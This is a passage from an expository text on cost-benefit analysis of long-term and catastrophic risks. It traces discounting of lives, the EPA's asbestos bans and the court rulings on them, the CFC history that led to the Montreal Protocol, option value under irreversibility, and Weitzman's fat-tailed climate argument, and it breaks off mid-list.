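At a 10% discount rate, preventing one death today is worth as much as preventing about seventeen deaths thirty years from now, compared with about 2.4 deaths at 3%. The choice of discount rate also matters in economic models of advanced AI.

The best argument for discounting lives is that not doing so leads to absurd advice. Suppose an agency can save one life for 10 million now, or invest the money at 3%. In thirty years it would have 24.3 million, enough to save 2.4 lives at the same price. If the agency discounts money but counts all lives equally, waiting looks better. The same reasoning will apply in thirty years, so the agency never saves anyone. The Fifth Circuit relied on a simpler version of this argument, reasoning that an agency that discounts a rule's costs must also discount its benefits, or the comparison is skewed.

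This argument is sound for an agency deciding when to spend a fixed safety budget. It is weaker when one person profits now and another dies later. The calculation treats 4.1 million today as equivalent to a 10 million loss in thirty years because the smaller sum could grow into the larger one. That helps the victim only if someone invests the money and pays it out, which asbestos companies mostly did not do. A congressional subcommittee that examined the ban in 1985 also objected to putting any price on life, and it recommended that the EPA not discount over the years between exposure and illness.

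Some of the disagreement is about the discount rate. People tend to value safety more as they grow richer. If that value rises by 2% a year, a life worth 10 million now is worth 18.1 million in thirty years, and discounting at 3% reduces that only to 7.5 million. Rothschild mentions the alternative of asking people what they would pay today to reduce their risk of dying in thirty years. That would replace a market interest rate with the preferences of the people at risk, although people may not judge such distant risks well.

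### The 1989 ban and its defeat in court

The EPA began work on asbestos in 1979. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed it to restrict a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk" if it chose the least burdensome adequate remedy. The White House's Office of Management and Budget held up the ban in the mid-1980s and pressed the agency to discount avoided cancers at 10%. EPA staff thought it was wrong to put a dollar value on a life, so their early analysis counted only medical bills and lost wages. On that basis the ban appeared to have a net cost of $2.3 billion, partly because many patients died quickly and so had lower medical bills.

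In July 1989 the agency issued a rule to phase out almost all asbestos products by 1996. It estimated that the rule would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives over thirteen years, or 148 after discounting at 3%. The average cost was therefore roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved, but the figure varied greatly between products.

| Product | Lives saved | Cost, $ million | Cost per life, $ million |
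|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | 207–263 | 6–8 |
| Paper products | 0.60 | 4–5 | 7–8 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Pipe | 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |

Most of the remaining benefit came from brakes and similar products, at a much lower cost per life. Subtracting the products in the table from the total suggests that this cost was less than $1 million per life.

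Asbestos companies sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New Orleans, struck the ban down. Its main objection, based on the statute, was that the EPA had compared a total ban with no further action and had not worked out the costs and benefits of measures in between, such as warning labels or stricter workplace controls. The judges said the EPA had to show that milder measures would fail before it could ban a product.

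The judges also objected to how the EPA had discounted the lives saved. They accepted discounting lives and the 3% rate, but the agency had discounted only over the years until each worker's exposure, much as the congressional subcommittee had recommended. The judges said it should have discounted over the years until the illness. If the illness came thirty years after exposure, this correction would have reduced the 148 lives to about 61.

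The judges also objected that the EPA had counted only thirteen years of benefits, which left out most of what the ban might achieve. They pointed out that a worker aged twenty would still be at risk more than thirty years after the calculation stopped. The agency had then used the uncounted lives to justify the cost of banning products such as pipe, but the judges wrote that unquantified benefits "never were intended as a trump card". They added in a footnote that over the thirteen years, toothpicks would kill more than twice as many Americans as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

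The EPA had also declined to assess the substitutes, some of which it knew to be carcinogenic. This was a serious omission for replacement brakes, because a small increase in road deaths would have wiped out the gain. It mattered less for new cars, nearly all of which already had asbestos-free disc brakes. The court's reasoning about pipe was less careful. It compared the few lives that the pipe ban would save with an estimate of up to twenty deaths a year from plants making PVC, the likely substitute. That estimate covered all the plants' production, but the court should have counted only the extra deaths from making enough PVC to replace asbestos pipe.

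The agency had based much of the estimated benefit on exposure estimates borrowed from similar jobs, and had disclosed this only after its hearings closed. Without those exposure estimates, the estimated number of lives saved by the gasket ban fell from 32 to about 7.

### Would a fuller calculation have saved the ban?

The EPA never reissued the rule, and for decades many environmentalists blamed cost-benefit analysis. Rothschild searched the agency's archives and concluded that it had the data to justify a ban on cost-benefit grounds. Her main calculation starts with the 1984 proposal, which the EPA expected to prevent 2,279 deaths among workers. She adds 10–20% for diseases the agency had left out and about 1,750 deaths among city residents, for a total of about 4,400. At $3.7 million a life, the middle of the EPA's recommended range, preventing those deaths is worth about $16 billion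 before discounting. With a 3% discount rate, she estimates benefits of $7.5 billion and costs of $5.8 billion. At 10%, the benefits are $1.4 billion and the costs $1.9 billion, so the ban narrowly fails the cost-benefit test.

Her figure for city residents assumes that the ban would remove all of their risk, although much of the asbestos in cities was already in buildings and would have stayed there. Her costs, on the other hand, look too high. If the $1.9 billion represents spending spread evenly over fifteen years, changing the discount rate from 10% to 3% raises it to only about $3 billion. Leaving out city residents would reduce the benefits at 3% to about $4.5 billion, which would still exceed the costs.

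By 1989, the delay had removed much of the ban's measurable benefit, because workplace rules had become stricter and companies had already dropped several asbestos products. Rothschild values the 202 lives that the final rule was estimated to save at about $330 million, against costs of about $450 million. The benefits exceed the costs only when Rothschild counts additional prevented deaths.

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can fairly say that it would have helped the EPA here, by favouring the quick removal of asbestos from new cars and spending the money for shingles on something that saved more lives. A good analysis would also have included a practical weakness of controlled use, the industry's preferred alternative. Nearly two-thirds of exposed workers were in workplaces too small for federal safety inspections. The judges answered a similar argument by saying that the remedy for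 poor enforcement was better enforcement. That is reasonable as law, but it is a poor basis for predicting how many workers would breathe the dust.

### The 2024 rule

In 2016 Congress amended the law so that the EPA may no longer consider cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, though it must still consider costs and benefits when choosing how to respond. In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining American uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, mainly in replacement brakes, gaskets, oilfield brake blocks and the diaphragms that some plants use to make chlorine. The phase-out periods run from months to years. The Environmental Defense Fund (2022) supported the proposed ban but complained that the EPA had again underestimated the benefits, partly by counting only some asbestos diseases.

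The agency moved to reconsider the rule in 2025 but dropped the attempt that July. On 19 November 2026, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the rule, so the ban remains in force. The court held that none of the challengers had standing, meaning that they had not properly shown an injury that entitled them to sue. It did not consider whether the ban was justified. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the same court had overturned a rule on methylene chloride, an industrial solvent, two months earlier. A challenger with better evidence of standing might therefore have won.

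Some challengers to the asbestos ban wanted a stricter rule. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, reports that a steelworkers' union lost partly because it referred to thousands of exposed gasket workers without naming one. A firefighters' union cited data showing that firefighters get mesothelioma at twice the normal rate, but the court called its claim of increased risk conjecture. A cost-benefit analysis can count people who will fall ill without identifying them, but those unidentified people could not bring this case. The ban does not cover asbestos already in American buildings.

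### Who paid

Asbestos pipe shows that a product can have a positive net benefit while severely harming a few people. Banning it would have cost $128 million to $227 million, or between 50 and 90 cents for each of 250 million Americans, and would have saved about three workers. At $3.7 million a life, saving them is worth about $11 million, so a net-benefit argument favours keeping the pipe. Keeping it also easily passes the compensation test, because the people who saved money could have paid each bereaved family $40 million and still been better off, but no mechanism existed to collect 50 cents from everyone who drank the water.

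Compensation had to come from employers, manufacturers and their insurers, often decades after the exposure. Workers could generally claim only for an illness, not for having breathed the dust, and by the time they fell ill they might have had several employers, some of which no longer existed. A large wave of lawsuits began only after 1973, when the Fifth Circuit ruled in favour of Clarence Borel, an insulation worker, against the manufacturers. According to Kazan-Allen, victims bore much of the financial burden as well as the illness, and taxpayers paid for the environmental clean-up.

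Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy on 26 August 1982 with 20 of its subsidiaries. It was still solvent on paper but faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected many more. The court-approved plan set up a trust to pay victims, including people who had not yet fallen ill. The trust ran short of money within a few years, so paying one victim in full would have left less for the others. From 1995 it paid claimants 10% of the agreed value of their claims, later reduced to 5%. Some three decades after the filing, a court stopped a woman from suing a former Manville subsidiary directly, because the plan bound future claimants too. Goldberg Segalla's *MidYear Compendium 2016* (2016), a law firm's digest of asbestos cases, reports the judge's view that her suit was unfair to the other victims.

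Congress later considered a national fund of about $110 billion but never passed it. The advocacy group EWG's report *asbestos think again* judged the fund far too small and cited an analysis that put the need at more than $300 billion over fifty years. Kazan-Allen reports a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965, the year after Selikoff's study, instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims and saved 41 billion of 67 billion guilders in building and compensation costs.

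### Why the insurers' losses came together

Insurance works well when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim for 1 million. It expects 100 claims, and the chance of more than 140 is below one in 10,000, so a reserve of 140 million will almost certainly be enough. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that a single cause triggers every policy, and otherwise there are no claims. The expected loss is still 100 million, but there is a 1% chance of losing 10 billion. An insurer that looks only at the expected loss would charge the same premium in both cases.

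Asbestos exposed insurers to many losses with a common cause. They had sold liability policies to many manufacturers over several decades, and losses on all of them depended on the same medical facts. Some American courts then ruled that one worker's illness could trigger every policy in force from the first exposure to the diagnosis. Policies that had looked profitable for thirty years produced claims at the same time. The harm to workers was latent and fairly likely, but the same deaths were a tail event for insurers.

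Lloyd's of London was particularly vulnerable to asbestos claims. It was a market in which wealthy individuals called Names backed insurance policies with their entire personal fortunes. Its syndicates normally closed each year's accounts by paying the next year's members to take over any remaining claims, so people who joined in the 1980s could inherit policies from the 1940s. Lloyd's lost about £8 billion on its business for 1988 to 1992. Asbestos was a major cause, though storms, an oil-rig explosion and pollution claims also contributed. The losses ruined many Names. In 1996 Lloyd's moved its old liabilities into a separate company, Equitas, to survive.

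Life insurers had recognised the danger much earlier. In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the Prudential insurance company, reported that American and Canadian life insurers generally refused to cover asbestos workers because of the assumed risk to their health. Liability insurers continued to cover the manufacturers into the 1980s.

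## CFCs: deciding whether to wait for proof

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers used from the 1930s in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids. Unlike asbestos, they are almost harmless to breathe, and they did their damage many kilometres above the ground. From 1974 scientists had a plausible theory that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, but for the next decade nobody had clearly measured any loss, so governments had to decide whether to wait for proof. When American officials finally did a full cost-benefit analysis, they found that the benefits of controls far outweighed the costs.

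### A safer refrigerant

In the 1920s most refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride. All three are poisonous, and ammonia and methyl chloride can also catch fire. A leak of ammonia or sulphur dioxide stings so badly that people usually flee, but methyl chloride has only a faint smell. Doctors in Chicago reported 29 poisonings and ten deaths from leaking household refrigerators in 1928 and 1929.

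General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked Thomas Midgley, the engineer behind leaded petrol, to find a better refrigerant. In 1928 he and two colleagues settled on the compound now known as CFC-12. A guinea pig breathed the first batch unharmed, but the next batch killed one. The team traced the death to an impure ingredient that had produced phosgene, a poison gas. Midgley later said that they had happened to open a pure bottle first and might have given up otherwise. In 1930 he filled his lungs with CFC-12 in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it.

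This demonstration was less misleading than the one in which he washed his hands in tetraethyl lead. Underwriters Laboratories, which tested products for American insurers, sorted refrigerants into six groups, with the most toxic in group 1. Sulphur dioxide was in group 1, because a concentration of 1% or less could kill or seriously injure guinea pigs within about five minutes. CFC-12 was in group 6. Animals could breathe air containing 20% of it for two hours without apparent injury. It was also nonflammable and did not corrode metal.

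These tests covered the dangers CFC-12 could pose in a kitchen. It passed them because it is extremely stable, and the same stability allows it to survive long enough to reach the ozone layer. Nobody in 1930 knew how it could do harm there or had a reason to look, so a net-benefit argument made that year would have left that harm out. Leaded petrol was different because its makers were selling a known poison.

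### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, between about 15 and 35 km up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and cataracts and damage plants. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found traces of CFC-11 in the air from Britain to Antarctica. He wrote in 1973 that these compounds posed no conceivable hazard, which was true of breathing them at such low concentrations.

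Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wondered what eventually happened to the gas. He and his colleague Mario Molina published an answer in *Nature* in June 1974:

1. CFCs do not dissolve in rain or react much with other gases in the lower atmosphere, so they spread around the world and slowly drift up into the stratosphere.
2. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom off the molecule.
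3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom can then repeat the process from the third step. It can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere, although it spends most of its time bound in hydrogen chloride or chlorine nitrate, two "reservoir" compounds that do not attack ozone.

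Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs last between 40 and 150 years in the atmosphere. The table gives more recent estimates of the lifetimes of CFCs and some related compounds. The last column shows how much ozone a tonne of each compound destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11, using the values in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that controls these compounds.

| Compound | Typical uses | Lifetime, years | Ozone destroyed per tonne |
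|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Foams, spray cans | 52 | 1 |
| CFC-12 | Refrigerators, car air conditioning | 102 | 1 |
| CFC-113 | Cleaning electronics | 93 | 0.8 |
| Halon-1301 | Fire extinguishers | 72 | 10 |
| HCFC-22 | Air conditioning | 12 | 0.055 |
| Methyl chloroform | Cleaning metal | 5 | 0.1 |

These lifetimes make mistakes slow to correct. If all emissions of CFC-12 stopped today, about 61% of the gas now in the air would remain in fifty years. Even when emissions are steady, the gas keeps building up until as much breaks down each year as people release. The EPA calculated in the 1980s that emissions would have to fall by about 85% to stop the rise.

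### The case for waiting

DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told Congress in 1974 that the theory of ozone depletion was speculative. This was fair, since nobody had yet detected chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere. The company promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. This promise left CFCs on sale until someone proved harm, as the Kehoe rule had done for leaded petrol.

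The industry also had a good argument about benefits. Refrigeration keeps food and vaccines from spoiling, and going back to the older refrigerants would have brought back the poisonings. New compounds would need years of toxicity testing. Industry representatives estimated that about $8 billion a year in American business and 200,000 jobs depended on CFCs.

A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences partly supported waiting in 1976. It thought that some regulation would almost certainly become necessary, but that a delay of a year or two would change the eventual ozone loss by only a fraction of a percentage point. That argument was reasonable for one short delay, but it could be made again when the two years were up, and thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the treaty.

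The academy's later forecasts also seemed to support sceptics who had argued for waiting. Its central estimate of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed constant rose from about 7% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979, but fell to 5–9% by 1982 and 2–4% by 1984.

The United States did not wait for proof before banning CFCs in spray cans, which accounted for about half of its CFC use. The European Environment Agency dates the ban to 1977, several years before most of Europe took similar action. Pumps, roll-on sticks and hydrocarbon propellants were cheap substitutes, although hydrocarbons are flammable. The government did not restrict CFCs in refrigerators, for which there was no such easy substitute. Growth in uses other than spray cans had brought world CFC production back to roughly its mid-1970s level by the time negotiators met in Montreal.

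### The hole that the models missed

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer above their Halley base was collapsing every spring. The October average had been about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s. By 1984 it was below 200. (A hundred Dobson units is the amount of ozone that would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground level.)

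Modellers had expected ozone to fall by a few per cent worldwide over many decades, with the largest changes at about 40 km. Over Halley it had fallen by about a third, much of that within ten years, and the loss occurred below 25 km. NASA's satellites had recorded the same drop, but the processing software marked readings below 180 units as probable errors, and the agency's scientists were still checking them when the British paper came out.

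The models failed because they included only reactions between gases. In the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form, and the two reservoir compounds react with each other on the surface of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into chlorine atoms. Free oxygen atoms are scarce at that height, so the fourth step of Molina and Rowland's cycle rarely happens. Instead, chlorine monoxide molecules join in pairs, and sunlight breaks up the combined molecule, which frees the chlorine to destroy ozone again. The polar vortex, a ring of winds around Antarctica, holds the cold air in place, as NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, explains in its account of that year's ozone hole.

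The models left out the important reactions, so better measurements of the reactions they included would not have revealed the hole. The academy's range of 2–4% covered uncertainty about the numbers in the calculation, but not the possibility that the calculation itself was wrong. That possibility is also a central problem in estimates of particle-collider risk. Farman's team found the hole because researchers at Halley had been measuring ozone since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs.

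### Option value

In 1974, the year Molina and Rowland published their theory, economists worked out a formal argument for caution. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, independently showed that an ordinary expected-value calculation favours irreversible choices too much when better information will arrive later.

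Suppose using a product brings a gain of 5 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it also does lasting harm of 45, and use in the first period is enough to make that harm unavoidable. The expected value of allowing use now is 10 − (0.2 × 45) = 1, which is positive, so a simple net-benefit argument supports allowing it.

Now suppose society waits one period, and research during that time shows whether the product is harmful. There is an 80% chance that it is safe, in which case people use it in the second period and gain 5. If it is harmful, nobody uses it. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, which is better than 1 even though it gives up all of the first period's gain.

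All of that 4 comes from learning. Without the research, using the product only in the second period would offer a gain of 5 against an expected harm of 9, so after waiting, the sensible choice would be never to use it. Arrow and Fisher subtract the value of the lost chance to learn from the value of immediate use, which changes it from plus 1 to minus 3. This result holds even if nobody dislikes risk.

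Immediate use passes the simple sum whenever the probability of harm is below about 22%, but waiting is better whenever it is above 12.5%. An analyst who relies on the simple sum will therefore make the wrong choice when the probability is between those two figures, even if every input is correct.

The result depends on how likely the research is to settle the question. If the chance is only 25%, waiting is worth a quarter of 4, or 1, and has no advantage. A decade of research on CFCs had raised and then lowered the academy's estimate without settling much.

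A ban can also have irreversible costs. The example assumes that nobody is using the product yet, but by 1974 CFCs were in most American homes. Banning them would have meant scrapping equipment and building new factories, and that money could not have been recovered if CFCs had turned out to be harmless. If this sunk cost is 2, waiting is worth 4 − 2 = 2 and is still the better choice. If it is above 3, allowing use now is better. This is a good reason to treat spray cans and refrigerators differently, because switching was cheap for spray cans and expensive for refrigerators. The cost of switching also grows with every new factory and car air conditioner, so letting use expand during the research makes it harder to act on the results.

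CFCs fit the example only roughly. Each year's emissions added to the harm, so acting late would still have prevented much of it. The European Environment Agency calls the effects irreversible, which is true in that nobody can remove the gas from the air, but the ozone layer recovers over several decades. Economists have since applied similar reasoning to irreversible damage in models of AI adoption.

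### The American cost-benefit analyses

In 1987 the White House Council of Economic Advisers compared the costs of CFC controls with the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer. It found that the benefits far exceeded the costs, whether it used the EPA's cost estimate or the industry's. The EPA published its own analysis in draft that year and in final form in 1988, comparing the Montreal Protocol with two alternatives, no controls and CFC cuts by the United States alone. The money figures are in billions of 1985 dollars and cover only effects on Americans.

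| | No controls | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Benefits | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |

The treaty's benefits were about 170 times its costs. Most of the benefits came from preventing more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. The United States would not have saved the ozone layer by acting alone, but it would have delayed the loss enough for the benefits to far exceed the costs.

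These figures are uncertain. The large loss without controls depends on the assumption that CFC use would have kept growing for decades. Many of the deaths would also have been far in the future, so the discount rate matters even more than it did for asbestos. Five million deaths at $3 million each come to $15 trillion. If they all happened a century after the decision, discounting at 3% would reduce this to about $780 billion, still 37 times the cost. At 7% it would be about $17 billion, less than the cost. Many of the deaths would have come sooner, which makes the case stronger, but an analyst could still have removed most of the benefit by choosing a high rate.

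The EPA's analysis also left out the ozone hole because its cause was still in dispute. The agency based its estimates on the gradual ozone losses in existing models. The treaty's negotiators set the hole aside for the same reason. The analysis supported controls even without the most alarming evidence, mainly because the expected harm from gradual losses was already so large.

Some officials wanted a cheaper remedy. Newspapers reported in May 1987 that Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, preferred hats, sunglasses and sun cream to a treaty. The judges in the asbestos case would have expected the EPA to consider milder measures like these. Such measures would have prevented some cancers but done nothing for crops or marine life.

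### Why governments signed

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Its opening text commits them to "precautionary measures". Industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and developing countries had ten more years to comply. At the time, American research aircraft were flying into the ozone hole from southern Chile. About two weeks later, scientists announced that the aircraft had measured chlorine monoxide rising sharply just where ozone fell.

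Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who proposed a margin of safety against catastrophe, credits the cost-benefit figures with much of the American support for the treaty. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), he points out that the United States expected to gain enormously at little cost and would have gained even by acting alone. American producers also hoped to profit from selling substitutes. In his account, the government led the negotiations because doing so was in the national interest.

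Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, puts more weight on how the negotiators designed the agreement. A small country gets nearly all the benefit of other countries' cuts whether or not it makes its own, and CFC producers could have moved to countries that stayed outside. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he argues that the treaty overcame both problems by restricting trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them. Once most of the large markets were members, staying out became expensive. From 1990 a fund also paid developing countries' extra costs. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, members agreed in November 2026 on a package of $695 million for 2027–2029, with $360 million in new contributions and $335 million carried over from earlier funding.

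The two accounts fit together fairly well. Sunstein's explains why the largest user of CFCs pushed for a treaty, and Barrett's explains why almost every other country followed. The EPA's figures covered only one country, and a large benefit to the world would not have persuaded each government to pay its share.

Halving CFC use would not have stopped chlorine from building up, but the treaty provided for regular scientific reviews, and members tightened the limits as the evidence improved. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for industrial countries. Starting with a partial cut that could be revised kept some of the option value that a simple choice between a ban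 and no ban would have lost.

### The world without a treaty

*What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (2009), by Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues, simulated a world without controls, in which emissions grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 compared with 1980, and 67% by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then collapsed within five years because the air there became cold enough for the kind of cloud chemistry that causes the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060, sunburning radiation in northern mid-latitude summers had more than doubled.

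In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues found that without the Montreal Protocol, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013, and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011. In 2021 Paul Young and colleagues also accounted for the damage that ultraviolet light does to plants, which would then absorb less carbon dioxide. They found that this effect and the warming from CFCs themselves, which are strong greenhouse gases, would together have made the world about 2.5°C hotter by 2100.

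The late-century simulations overstate what the treaty achieved because they assume that nobody would have reacted. Governments would surely have banned CFCs well before two-thirds of the ozone layer had gone. But CFCs stay in the atmosphere so long that much of the damage would still have lasted for decades, and the sudden simulated collapse in the tropics suggests that a steady decline would have been a poor guide to later losses.

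Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, there could have been a catastrophic ozone hole over the whole world, in every season, by the 1970s. Atom for atom, bromine destroys many times more ozone than chlorine, because sunlight quickly breaks up the compounds that hold it in inactive form and because it does not need polar clouds to become active. Chemists in the 1970s would probably not have known enough to identify the cause, and Crutzen concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky.

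Bromine costs more than chlorine, so the choice of chlorine was not pure chance. But halon-1301, which contains bromine, was sometimes used as a low-temperature refrigerant, and it is non-flammable and low in toxicity. A cost-benefit analysis based on the tests available in 1930 would not have revealed the difference in danger between the two elements' compounds. This part of the CFC story comes closest to a tail risk, although nobody at the time could have given it a probability.

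### The recovery so far

Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

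The hole still varies a great deal with the weather. In 2025 it was one of the weakest in over two decades, and WMO (2026) put the greatest ozone shortfall that season at 36.7 million tonnes, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. In 2026 an unusually strong polar vortex produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of records. NOAA reports that it covered 27.1 million square kilometres at its peak, and cites Newman's estimate that it could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

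The ozone layer over the Antarctic may take longer to recover than the 2022 assessment expected. *NASA Confirms* (Cassella, 2026) gives the 2070s as the current estimate. One cause is a treaty exemption for CFCs and similar compounds that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals. Negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only about 0.5% of the material would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these emissions are slowing the recovery. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports that the leaks, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay it by up to ten years.

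## Climate change: when the expected loss may have no finite value

American officials could leave the ozone hole out of their analysis of CFCs because the benefits of preventing gradual ozone loss already exceeded the treaty's costs many times over. Cost-benefit analyses of climate change did not find such a large gap between benefits and costs. For the warming that scientists thought most likely, the best-known analysis recommended a carbon tax that would start small and rise over the century. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that such analyses had barely counted the worst outcomes. He also proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from those outcomes is infinite. He later called the infinite result absurd, but economists still disagree about how much a decision should depend on disasters whose probability nobody can measure.

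### The standard calculation

The Yale economist William Nordhaus developed DICE, a model that links economic growth to emissions, emissions to warming and warming to lost output. It relies heavily on three inputs: climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air (the best guess is 3°C); the damage function, which converts warming into lost output; and the discount rate. The model then finds the tax at which cutting one more tonne of emissions costs as much as the damage that tonne would do. Economists call the money value of that damage the social cost of carbon. In the 2008 version of DICE, the best tax was about $7 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2005, rising to about $55 by 2100.

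The share of output lost at a warming of T degrees was aT²/(1 + aT²), with a set at 0.002388. Warming of 2°C therefore reduces output by 1%, 4°C by 4%, 6°C by 8% and 10°C by only 19%. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shows how little even the 10°C loss matters in the calculation. If output grows by 2% a year, in two centuries it will be about 55 times today's level without warming and 44 times with 10°C of warming. Growth of 1.9% a year without warming would have the same result as the 10°C case.

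Discounting shrinks the loss further. One year's loss in that distant future equals eleven times today's output, but at a discount rate of 4% a year its present value is about 0.4% of today's output. If the chance of such warming is one in twenty, the expected loss is about 0.02% of today's output.

A loss of a fifth of output is strangely low for 10°C of warming. According to a study that Weitzman cites, at 11–12°C more than half of today's population would live in places where the heat would at times kill people after about six hours of exposure. Weitzman acknowledges that Nordhaus designed the damage function for mild warming and never meant it to be used at such temperatures. He preferred an exponential formula, in which the share of output remaining is exp(−aT²). But with the same value of a, that formula gives a loss of 21% at 10°C. The two formulas differ substantially only at much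 higher temperatures, such as 20°C, where the exponential gives a loss of 62% and Nordhaus's gives 49%. The low figure for 10°C comes mainly from extending a smooth curve fitted to small losses at 2 or 3°C.

The DICE model also assumes that extra wealth can make up for climate damage, as when people buy air conditioning to cope with heat. If the damage is mainly to health or wild species, wealth is a poor substitute. Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson changed this one assumption and found that the optimal emission cuts became much deeper, even with no uncertainty about temperature.

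### How likely is extreme warming?

Some effects of warming cause more warming. Melting ice, for example, uncovers darker water that absorbs more sunlight. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, models these feedbacks with a simple formula, in which climate sensitivity is about 1.2°C divided by (1 − f), and f measures the strength of the feedbacks. A value of 0.6 gives 3°C, 0.8 gives 6°C and 0.9 gives 12°C. Equal uncertainty in both directions about f therefore means much more uncertainty about how high the sensitivity could be than about how low.

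The shape of the upper tail matters a great deal. Weitzman compared a fat-tailed Pareto distribution with a thin-tailed normal one, both with a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of 4.5°C or more.

| Climate sensitivity of at least | 4.5°C | 6°C | 10°C | 12°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat tail | 15% | 6% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Thin tail | 15% | 2% | 0.00007% | 0.00000003% |

Weitzman's estimates changed considerably. In his 2007 working paper, *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, he assumed a 2% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 8°C. In the 2009 article he added the warming that would follow if thawing soils and seabeds released their methane, and put the chance of more than 10°C at 5% and of more than 20°C at 1%. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

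Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected to how Weitzman had obtained these figures. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits of 22 studies, which gives a small, noisy study as much influence as a precise one. Combining the evidence first and then calculating the limit would normally give a lower figure. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 assessment also implies a lower risk. Its very likely range of 2–5°C leaves roughly a 5% chance of more than 5°C, compared with about 11% on Weitzman's fat-tailed curve. However, a narrower range does not determine how fast the probabilities fall beyond it.

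### The dismal theorem in five steps

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" does not depend on any of these temperature estimates. It concerns what anyone can learn about rare disasters from limited data.

1. **The value of consumption.** Let consumption per person be 1 today and C in about two centuries, after subtracting climate damage. The value of one extra unit, its marginal utility, is C^(−η), where η is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. With η at 2, people left with a tenth of today's consumption value an extra unit 100 times as much as people do now.
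2. **A known spread.** Let Y be the natural logarithm of C, and suppose it follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The expected marginal utility is then exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite. With η at 2 and μ at 0, it is 7.4 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2 and about 66 million when s is 3.
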